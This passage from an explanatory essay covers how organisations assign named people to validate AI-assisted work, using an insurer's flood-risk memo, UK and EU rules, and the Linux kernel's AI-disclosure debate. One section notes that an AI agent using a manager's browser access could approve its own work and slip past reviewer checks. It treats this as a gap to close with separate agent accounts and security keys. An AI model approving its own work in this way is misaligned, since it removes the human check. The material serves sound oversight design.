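| | Any careful reader could find the error | Only a specialist could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Small or easily reversed loss | The producer checks | The producer labels the work as unvalidated, and a specialist samples it |
| Large or lasting loss | A named colleague checks | A named specialist validates before release |

The West Ham match belongs in the bottom left, because anyone could have looked it up. The flood estimate belongs in the bottom right.

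A company can set the line between small and large losses with a rough calculation. Suppose a morning of the hydrologist's time costs £400, one estimate in ten contains a serious error, and the hydrologist catches 80% of those errors. Validation then prevents 8% of the potential loss, so it pays for itself when an error would cost more than £5,000. The rainwater error would leave premiums £120,000 a year too low, so validation would save £9,600 on average. If the underwriting manager could catch half of such errors without help, validation would prevent only a further 4% of the potential loss, and the threshold would rise to £10,000. Few companies know these numbers precisely, but a rough threshold still lets an analyst see which memos need a hydrologist.

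Financial firms will probably grade AI uses in a similar way. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* summarises a July 2026 study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. The study predicts that firms will allow more automation for routine or easily reversed tasks and apply stronger controls to high-value ones.

The company should then add up the hours the map requires of each specialist. If five entries need the hydrologist, and each comes up four times a month and takes four hours each time, the hydrologist needs 80 hours a month for them. If the hydrologist has only 40, the company can hire, raise the threshold or produce less. Bara argues that a team without enough time for validation should change its plan and leave the validation as it is.

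### Names, promises and limits

The map should name people rather than posts or teams, because a post can be vacant and everyone in "the hydrology team" can assume a colleague will do the check. Each person's deputy must be able to do the same check and should not hold another role in the same piece of work. If the underwriting manager stood in for the hydrologist, the map would look complete, but nobody competent would have checked the flood figure. A company with only one hydrologist needs an outside consultant as deputy.

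A deputy also needs explicit authority. According to *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2025), the FCA planned to keep a rule that someone temporarily filling a senior manager's post cannot take on certain key responsibilities. The firm must give those responsibilities to another senior manager.

Each person should certify something specific enough to be true. If a hydrologist writes, "The flood chance covers every kind of flood in these policies; I have not checked the repair cost," the manager knows what still needs checking. The manager would learn almost nothing from "Checked by hydrology." The manager knows no hydrology but can honestly certify that the memo is complete and that the validators signed this version of it.

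Limits can apply to money, purpose and time. The hydrologist's approval might be valid only for setting premiums, and might expire after a year or as soon as someone edits the figure.

The producer can disclose AI use in a short note on each memo, listing which claims rest on AI output, which system generated them, what the producer asked it and which sources the producer opened. Everyone should fill in the note, including senior staff, since a partner supplied the false citations in *Johnson*. Offering "no AI used" as an answer makes the note routine, so it doesn't single anyone out.

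However, validation shouldn't depend on the note. If the hydrologist validates every flood figure that goes into premiums, whatever its origin, an analyst can't avoid the check by hiding their use of a chatbot. This takes more of the hydrologist's time, but it can also catch mistakes people make without AI.

### When the validator objects or is away

A validator with the right to stop release can hold the memo until they withdraw their objection or someone with authority overrules it. The validator should give a reason and object only to matters within their own field. Without a way to overrule objections, one specialist could hold up the company's business indefinitely. The decision owner should do this in writing, rather than the manager who wants the memo out by Friday, because the decision owner answers for the result.

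If the validator is unavailable, the memo should go to the deputy. It should not go out by default, because that would treat the hydrologist's silence as approval, as happened with the original email. If the deputy is also away, the decision owner can wait or accept an unvalidated figure within a tighter limit. For the flood estimate, waiting could mean keeping last year's premiums for another month, and accepting the figure could mean pricing on a deliberately high one. If the figure is used unvalidated, the memo should state that no hydrologist has checked it. Waiting is sometimes more dangerous, for example when the figure is for a flood warning. But a company that uses unvalidated figures every week has too few validators.

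### RACI and RAPID charts

Many organisations already have charts of who does what, and may hope to add AI to them. In a RACI chart, responsible people do a task, one accountable person answers for it, consulted people give their views beforehand and informed people hear about it afterwards. The consultancy Bain & Company developed RAPID for decisions. Someone recommends an action, people with an "agree" role must accept it, others give input, one person decides and somebody carries out the decision.

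Most RACI charts would list the hydrologist as consulted. The analyst could meet that requirement by emailing the memo and allowing a few days for a reply, and the hydrologist could meet it by writing "looks fine" after thirty seconds. If the hydrologist instead replied that the figure was wrong, the manager could note this view and send the memo to the committee anyway without anyone violating the chart.

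| Label | Duty to check? | Power to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted (RACI) | No | No |
| Input (RAPID) | No | No |
| Agree (RAPID) | Not by itself | Yes, until the person who decides settles the dispute |
| Validator (authority map) | Yes, for the points listed | Yes, until the decision owner overrules in writing |

RAPID's "agree" role is close to what the hydrologist needs, but people can agree to something they haven't read, so the map also has to state what the validator checks. A company that prefers RACI can make "validate the flood chance" a separate task, with the hydrologist responsible, and forbid release until it is complete. Some organisations add letters to RACI for verifying and signing off, which has much the same effect.

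The power to block also causes delays. If five people can each block a memo, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing by Friday, the memo has only a 59% chance of going out on time. It makes sense to reserve the power for people who check something that nobody else on the map can.

### One decision owner or several

A single decision owner is usually better than a committee. A validator who stops a memo needs someone who can settle the matter the same day. A single owner also can't assume, as a committee member might, that someone else has read the appendix. RAND reports that people showed less automation bias when researchers made them accountable for their performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That supports personal accountability, although it isn't a comparison of single owners with committees.

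The case for sharing ownership is strongest when no one person understands the whole decision. A flood insurance premium, for example, depends on hydrology, repair costs and competitors' prices. A single owner may focus on their own speciality and neglect the others, or be blamed for a system that other departments control. Two owners can also correct each other. The *Standard for accountability* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency allows government agencies to split accountability for a use of AI between business and technology staff, and recommends that they consider doing so.

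Dividing a responsibility is safer than holding all of it jointly. The hydrologist can answer for the flood chance and a claims specialist for the repair cost, and each knows exactly what to check. Someone also has to answer for combining the two. If the flood chance covered all 200 houses but the repair cost came only from claims on bungalows, the total could be wrong even if both specialists were right.

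A company that wants to keep its committee can make the chair the decision owner. The committee debates, and the chair decides and answers for the result. Under the Australian standard, an agency can similarly make the chair of a body its accountable official for AI policy.

### The completed map for flood exposure

This entry covers the expected flood loss that the insurer uses to set household premiums. An error would be expensive, and only a specialist could find it. The table gives job titles, but a real map would have names next to them.

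| Role | Person | Deputy | Certifies | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Junior analyst | Another analyst | Which claims came from AI, the question asked, the sources opened and what the analyst could not judge | May draft the memo but not send it to the committee |
| Validator, flood chance | Company hydrologist | Outside consultant | The flood chance covers every kind of flood in the policies | May stop release; does not cover repair costs |
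| Validator, repair cost | Senior claims adjuster | Second adjuster | The cost per flood matches recent claims for similar houses | May stop release; does not cover flood chance |
| Approver | Underwriting manager | Deputy manager | The memo is complete, the total follows from the validated figures and both validators signed this version | May not release without both signatures or a written exception |
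| Decision owner | Head of property insurance, as chair of the pricing committee | Chief underwriting officer | Has read the stated limits and accepts the remaining risk | Expected losses up to £500,000 a year; larger ones go to the chief underwriting officer |

If neither flood validator is available, the head of property insurance may extend last year's premiums for up to 30 days. Any other use of an unvalidated figure needs the chief underwriting officer's written consent. Validation lapses after 12 months or when the policies change.

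Suppose the analyst produces the same wrong memo. The AI gives an expected loss of £120,000. The analyst notes that the one-in-a-hundred flood chance came from a chatbot, that the linked map is real and that they can't judge whether it is the right map. The claims adjuster checks the £60,000 repair cost against recent claims, then signs.

The estimate should stop at the hydrologist, who has to read the policies to certify that the flood chance covers every kind of flood in them. The policies include rainwater flooding, so the hydrologist holds the memo and puts the chance at one in fifty. The analyst changes the total to £240,000, and both validators sign the new version. The adjuster's second signature takes a minute because the repair cost hasn't changed. The manager then releases the memo, and the committee uses the right figure to set prices.

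If the analyst forgets to send the memo to the hydrologist, the manager should stop it, since the manager can see that a signature is missing without knowing anything about floods. West Midlands Police had an intelligence commander but apparently no such check before the report went out.

The map wouldn't stop the error from reaching customers if the hydrologist signed without reading the policies, though the head of property insurance would know which check had failed. To prevent this, an insurer has to find out whether people do the checks they certify.

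### Rules that already require named people

The closest existing models are Britain's Senior Managers Regime for financial firms, the EU's AI Act, the Australian standard, and two voluntary documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

| Model | What it requires | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
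| UK Senior Managers Regime | A map of senior people's responsibilities | Banks, larger insurers and certain other large financial firms |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Australia's accountability standard | An accountable official, and an owner for each AI use within the policy's scope | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities, such as federal departments |
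| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Govern 2.1 | Documented roles and lines of communication that staff understand | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Senior management assigns responsibilities and authority for managing AI | Nobody by law; an organisation may need to comply for certification or a contract |

The British rules, in the FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, would very probably bind the insurer if it were a real UK company. They require an up-to-date management responsibilities map with names, duties and reporting lines. The map should show that every responsibility has an owner. A firm that gives one of the regulator's prescribed responsibilities to several people jointly must record why, and should explain how they will carry it out. When someone takes over a senior post, the firm must take reasonable steps to give them the information they need,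 including "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". Insurers must keep every old version of their maps for ten years, or six for one class of insurer. The FCA expects that a small, simple firm's map may fit on one sheet.

This map would probably include the head of property insurance but not the analyst or the hydrologist, because it shows who is in charge of an area. An authority map also needs to show who checks a particular kind of conclusion within that area.

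Being on the British map has legal consequences. The FCA (2017) can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a relevant requirement, the manager was responsible for the activity in question, and the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* adds that the regulator will consider the firm's map when deciding what the manager was responsible for. A manager named on the map is therefore not liable for every error in their area, but will find it harder to argue that someone else was responsible for it.

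It is still unclear what counts as reasonable steps with AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves a tool after good test results, knowing that it might sometimes fail. The tool reaches the same outcome as before, but much faster, for 95% of customers and fails badly for the other 5%. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but considers this arguable under the current rules. It also notes that regulators have declined to create a dedicated senior manager role for AI. Several managers may be responsible when AI affects their areas, and none of them can simply pass that responsibility to the head of technology.

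A committee of MPs asked the FCA in January 2026 to explain the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among its three main topics. But in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the FCA's publication gives little indication of what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports a reminder in November that the business and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use AI agents. The reminder makes clear who is responsible but doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

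Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the qualities an overseer needs, and its list of competence, training, authority and support would be a good test for any validator. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it through a law that, according to Cooley, took effect on 27 July. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The high-risk list covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in property insurance, so the article would not apply to the flood estimate. The article also concerns oversight of an AI system, and an overseer could monitor the system competently without reading a particular memo.

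The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI accountability* makes the Australian rules mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities. Each entity must keep a register of AI uses that fall within the government's policy and share it with the agency every six months. For each use, the register must give the owner's name and email address and a risk rating. The owner is responsible for having the use's impact assessed and the use monitored, but can delegate both tasks. The required fields don't include who validates individual outputs, so a department could complete its register and still have nobody to check a flood estimate. The department could add a column naming the person who validates each use's outputs.

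Govern 2.1 and ISO/IEC 42001 leave even more for the organisation to decide. They are useful to a company that has no regulator asking for a map, but neither specifies that a hydrologist should have the power to stop a memo.

### HAIF: a detailed but untested proposal

Bara's Human–AI Integration Framework (HAIF) covers individual tasks, which most of these rules do not. A team rates each task on how well defined it is, how feasible it is to verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well AI has done on that kind of task before. The ratings place the task in a tier or rule out AI.

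| Tier | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person who does the work | Check as part of the work |
| 2 | Produces the output | Review all of it before delivery |
| 3 | Produces the output | Review a sample, starting at 20% |
| 4 | Works alone within set bounds | Handle exceptions and audit periodically |

A team promotes a task from tier 1 after at least three cycles of good results, from tier 2 after at least five more, and from tier 3 after at least eight more. With two-week cycles, a task would take at least 32 weeks to reach tier 4. Any team member can demote a task immediately, without approval. This gives even junior staff a limited right to stop, which the insurer's map does not.

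Bara's decision table would bar AI from the flood estimate, because an error would be serious and only an expert could verify the figure. That is safer than the insurer's map, but it rules out the analyst's draft even when a hydrologist would check it. The table also bars AI from any high-consequence task on which it has no record, and it lets AI build a record only through use at lower tiers. This makes it hard for AI to qualify for serious tasks, even those that are easier to verify. A company could instead build the record by running the AI alongside its human experts for a few months without acting on the AI's answers.

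HAIF has had no field test. Bara demonstrates it with an invented six-person software team. In the example, review catches a wrong business rule, but sampling misses a faulty test. This shows how the procedure is meant to work, but not that it reduces errors, because Bara also chose the errors. The team also departs from the table by letting AI assist with a script that moves live customer data. That is a high-consequence task on which AI has only an "emerging" record, and the only rows that cover that combination rule out AI.

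The thresholds and the overhead of about 45 minutes per two-week cycle are Bara's estimates. The overhead excludes validation, which Bara expects to take 30–60% of the time a person used to need for the whole task. A flood estimate that used to take ten hours would therefore need three to six hours of review.

For teams that want to do less, Bara suggests starting with three habits: put an owner's name on everything AI produces, have the owner check it against a list, and regularly review whether AI is helping or creating extra work. Almost any team could try this, but it would not have corrected the flood estimate if the owner had been the analyst, because Bara's checklist for documents has the owner check whether each source exists and supports the claim, and the river map passes both checks.

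## How to make assigned authority hold in daily work

Under the insurer's authority map, the underwriting manager may not release the flood memo until both specialists have signed it. But if the manager can still email the memo without their signatures, the rule works only when people remember it and aren't rushed. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, had a sound rule about checking AI citations, but nobody followed it for the motion that went wrong.

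### Blocking release without the right approvals

The insurer could have the pricing committee refuse any paper that doesn't come through a system that controls release. The analyst uploads the memo, and the release button stays disabled until the hydrologist and the claims adjuster have both approved it. Each approval should apply to one version only, so that changing the total afterwards cancels it.

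An AI agent that works in a manager's browser may have the manager's access, including the ability to approve work. The company can give agents separate accounts that can draft and upload but not approve, and ask people to confirm approvals with something an agent can't operate, such as a physical security key.

Software teams already use controls like these. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, a project can keep a file called CODEOWNERS that lists who is responsible for each part of the code. When someone proposes a change to a part, GitHub sends its owners a review request. An optional setting prevents anyone from merging the change until an owner approves it. An insurer could make the hydrologist the owner of the file of flood probabilities while letting anyone change the website's colours.

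The setting has gaps. If the CODEOWNERS file lists five owners for the same code, any one of them can approve a change, so the least careful can decide. Administrators may be able to bypass the rule. Someone could also remove the hydrologist from the file, so the file needs an owner too. GitHub stops people from approving their own pull requests, but if an agent opens one under its own account, the person who prompted it may count as an independent reviewer. In that case, the project should require approval from someone else.

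Approvals slow work down, and how much of the delay a company can remove depends on its cause. If a memo waits eight days for a check that takes four hours, the problem is the queue, and a deputy or a fixed weekly slot would shorten it. If the company requires approval for too many kinds of work, it can exempt some of them. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect critical matters such as revenue or compliance. Instead of approving every memo, the hydrologist could also approve a method once, such as a table of flood chances by postcode that analysts may use for a year. None of this helps with an urgent question of a new kind, which will still take the hydrologist a morning.

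### Labels that stay with the figure

The analyst's note about AI use is attached to the memo, but someone may copy only the £120,000 into the committee's slides. A label is more likely to be copied with the figure if it sits in the same sentence or cell, such as "£120,000 (flood chance from a chatbot, not validated)". Hidden file properties are less reliable because they disappear when someone retypes the number or takes a screenshot. Better still, the slide can draw the figure and its label from one shared record, so that both change when the hydrologist corrects the estimate.

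Any such label depends on the producer's honesty. The developers of Linux asked contributors to label AI-assisted work, and gave up after eight months.

### The Linux kernel drops its label and keeps the signature

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers and on Android phones. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. A maintainer, who looks after one part of the kernel, decides whether to accept each patch. Contributors can't add code to the official kernel themselves.

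Each patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. According to Android's copy of the kernel's sign-off rules, the contributor uses this line to certify that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on. They do not certify that the code works.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation adds further requirements. It currently states that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally make the certification these tags represent. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign it off and take full responsibility for it.

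The same document contains instructions for AI tools. Unless a bug is trivial, an assistant that finds one must try to demonstrate it, and stop if it turns out not to be real. The assistant must also test its fix, state what it could not test, and never send anything itself. A careless user can ignore these instructions, but the maintainer can still refuse the patch.

Until October 2026, contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" tag to AI-assisted patches. At first the tag named the tool and the model version. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for including these details in a message to the mailing list. Developers could find the code a particular model had helped write if a copyright ruling went against that model, or if it proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet declined to guess whether either use would ever matter.

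Many contributors ignored the rule. Corbet counted 706 tagged changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Vlastimil Babka, whom Stoakes (2026) quotes, thought enforcement was impossible because a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise, so the rule "penalizes those who disclose". According to Koolstra (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, wanted to get more people to comply because he found the tags useful.

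In August the project tried a compromise, shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), who proposed the change, had complained that naming models gave AI companies free advertising. Corbet said in the same exchange that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches, so even an accurate label did not always reach the finished code.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the next version up to its seventh release candidate had the tag. By then Kroah-Hartman also supported removing it. The maintainers agreed to remove it at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, and the current documentation no longer includes a request for it.

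Maintainers could learn little from the absence of a tag. Suppose 30 of 100 patches involve AI, but only 10 of those have the tag. Then 20 of the 90 untagged patches, or 22%, also involve AI, so a missing tag lowers the chance that a patch involves AI only from 30% to 22%.

Linux kernel contributors still have a duty to disclose AI-generated code, despite headlines such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks them to explain which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested the result. They must also understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, a maintainer may reject the patches without a detailed review. According to Linuxiac, the October proposal did not change these guidelines.

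Maintainers now prefer this information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent record of each change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that if serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. That is a real loss, though tags on only some of the AI-assisted code would also have given an incomplete answer.

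Stricter rules would probably have led more people to hide their AI use. The kernel can do without the tag because a maintainer decides on every patch and usually knows that part of the code well. The underwriting manager doesn't know floods that well, so the insurer still needs the map's rule that the hydrologist validates every flood figure used for premiums. A company can also stop punishing people who disclose their AI use. Neither measure reveals which chatbot an analyst used on a private phone.

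Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes banning AI tools and thinks developers should understand what they are doing. In October he submitted ten patches for which Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction. According to reports quoted by Slashdot, reviewers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a particular order. So the project still needed other people's review even when its most senior developer had signed the patches. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developers now also run several AI models on each patch to review it.

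### When people disagree

A right to refuse work is of little use if people are challenged for using it. Stoakes, who reviews kernel patches, described ignoring submissions that looked like careless AI output and then "being second-guessed enormously", which exhausted him. He wanted it to be totally clear that reviewers may ignore such submissions.

Under the insurer's map, the hydrologist can already hold a memo and the head of property insurance can overrule the hold. An escalation route adds a deadline. If the hydrologist holds the flood memo on Tuesday, the manager might have until noon on Wednesday to correct it or ask the head to decide, and nobody may release it in the meantime. The analyst needs a route that bypasses the manager, for example to the risk department, because the manager may have told them to delete a warning.

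The company should track how these disputes end. If the head overrules nine of the hydrologist's ten objections, the hydrologist may be objecting too often or may have no influence. Checking which objections later proved correct would help show which.

### Measuring whether review is real

The simplest way to check a review is to measure how long it took. A 20-page report might contain 6,000 words, which take 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a manager who approves it after three minutes has not read it all. Review times can expose impossibly fast reviews, such as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds, but they can't identify good ones, because a manager who takes 40 minutes may not have spent them reading. If staff learn that the company ranks them by review time, they will leave documents open for longer.

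Rejection rates are also hard to interpret alone. Suppose two managers each receive 200 memos, and one sends back 24 while the other sends back four. The second may be careless or may have better analysts. If the company assigned the memos at random, both sets should be similar in quality, and the difference in rejections probably comes from the managers. That still doesn't show which manager is right, so someone should reread a few of the memos that only the stricter one would have questioned. Setting a target for rejections would be a mistake, because managers could meet it by sending memos back for trivial faults such as punctuation.

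The number of errors found after release is the measure closest to what the company cares about. But errors can take years to appear, and the number will also fall if the company stops looking for them. The insurer could pay an outside hydrologist to fully validate ten randomly chosen released memos each quarter, which would take 40 hours at four hours per memo. For each error, the company should record which check in the map should have caught it.

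A faster test is for someone outside the review team to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers find. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose the insurer plants 40 errors in a month's memos. The reviewers catch 28 of them, or 70%, and also find 12 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 17 real errors (12 ÷ 0.7), and the reviewers missed about five.

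That assumption can easily fail. Suppose half the planted errors were typing mistakes, which reviewers always caught, and half were wrong assumptions about floods, as the 12 real errors were.

| | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Real errors found | Estimated real errors | Estimated to have escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors together | 40 | 28 | 70% | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Typing mistakes | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
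| Wrong flood assumptions | 20 | 8 | 40% | 12 | 30 | 18 |

The estimate for the same month's reviews is now 18 missed errors. It is therefore best to copy the planted errors from mistakes that people or AI systems have made in similar work, such as leaving out rainwater, and to report each kind of error separately.

Chance also adds uncertainty, because with only 40 planted errors, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 82%. Even if planted and real errors were equally hard to find, the number of escaped errors could therefore be between about three and ten.

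The insurer also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who marked every figure as wrong would catch all 40 planted errors. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors but not where. If they know which weeks contain planted errors, they will probably check more carefully than usual in those weeks, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. Whoever plants the errors must keep a list, and the release system should block each memo until that person confirms that the planted errors have been removed, so that none of them affects the price of flood cover.

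### Does naming someone make them more careful?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Participants carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss problems the aid had failed to report and less likely to follow its wrong advice.

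Professionals may respond differently. In an earlier experiment with 25 airline pilots, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect, though with so few pilots it could have missed a moderate one. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. That feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to have it.

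*Check the Box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) is a more recent test, using AI recommendations about job applicants. The researchers told some participants that they were responsible for the decision and others that the system could make errors. The warning led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. This study is closer than the 2000 experiment to what happens when a company puts someone's name in a table and changes nothing else, though it was not an exact replication.

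The kind of accountability seems to matter. Lerner and Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concluded that people think most self-critically when, before forming an opinion, they know they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views are unknown to them. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and asks how people reached their decision, not only how it turned out. An underwriting manager who expects a hydrologist's questions about the memo therefore has more reason to read it closely than one who only expects blame if the company loses money.

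Official evaluations of Britain's Senior Managers Regime are more favourable, but they rely largely on firms' opinions. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. They may well be right, but they were answering a regulator that supervises them, and the figure does not measure how many bad decisions the regime prevented. A 2019 FCA review of banks found that many could not explain what a breach of its conduct rules would look like in their own business, so staff may not have known how their assigned duties applied to their work.

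### Records without owners, and owners without power

A company could have locked releases, labels and complete logs even if nobody there understands its decisions. Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, argues that an audit trail records what happened but doesn't show who understood it or accepted responsibility. He proposes asking whether a senior leader could defend the reasoning behind a major decision three years later, without preparation or documents.

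Shabad's example is Danske Bank, whose chief executive resigned in 2018 on the day the bank published its own investigation into a money-laundering scandal. Denmark's financial regulator found that the bank's directors and executives could not answer some of its questions. It also found that they had not documented their decisions well enough, so the case supports keeping better records as well as having people who understand the records.

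Asking decision owners to explain a decision after a month, with the memo in front of them, would be fairer than asking them after three years without documents. The longer test measures memory as much as ownership, and many owners will have changed jobs by then. A month after the pricing decision, for example, the hydrologist could ask the head of property insurance why the flood chance was one in fifty and what would change that estimate. A head who can't answer signed the memo without understanding the decision. More detailed logs wouldn't fix this, so the company would have to give the head time to question the specialists before deciding, or give the decision to someone who has that time.

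Clear ownership can also make it easier to find a scapegoat. Suppose the company gives the hydrologist nine minutes to validate an estimate that takes a morning to check, and the estimate proves wrong. Management may stop investigating once it sees the hydrologist's name on the estimate. A label or a blocked release button makes this worse, because both produce a record that the hydrologist approved the figure.

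The right to hold a memo protects the hydrologist if the company lets them use it when they have too little time. Records of workload, objections and decisions to overrule them also help, because they can show that the head of property insurance knew about the problem and released the memo anyway. But the people who set the workload may also decide whom to discipline, and they can ignore those records. Someone who doesn't report to them should therefore investigate serious errors, with the power to examine their decisions as well as the hydrologist's.
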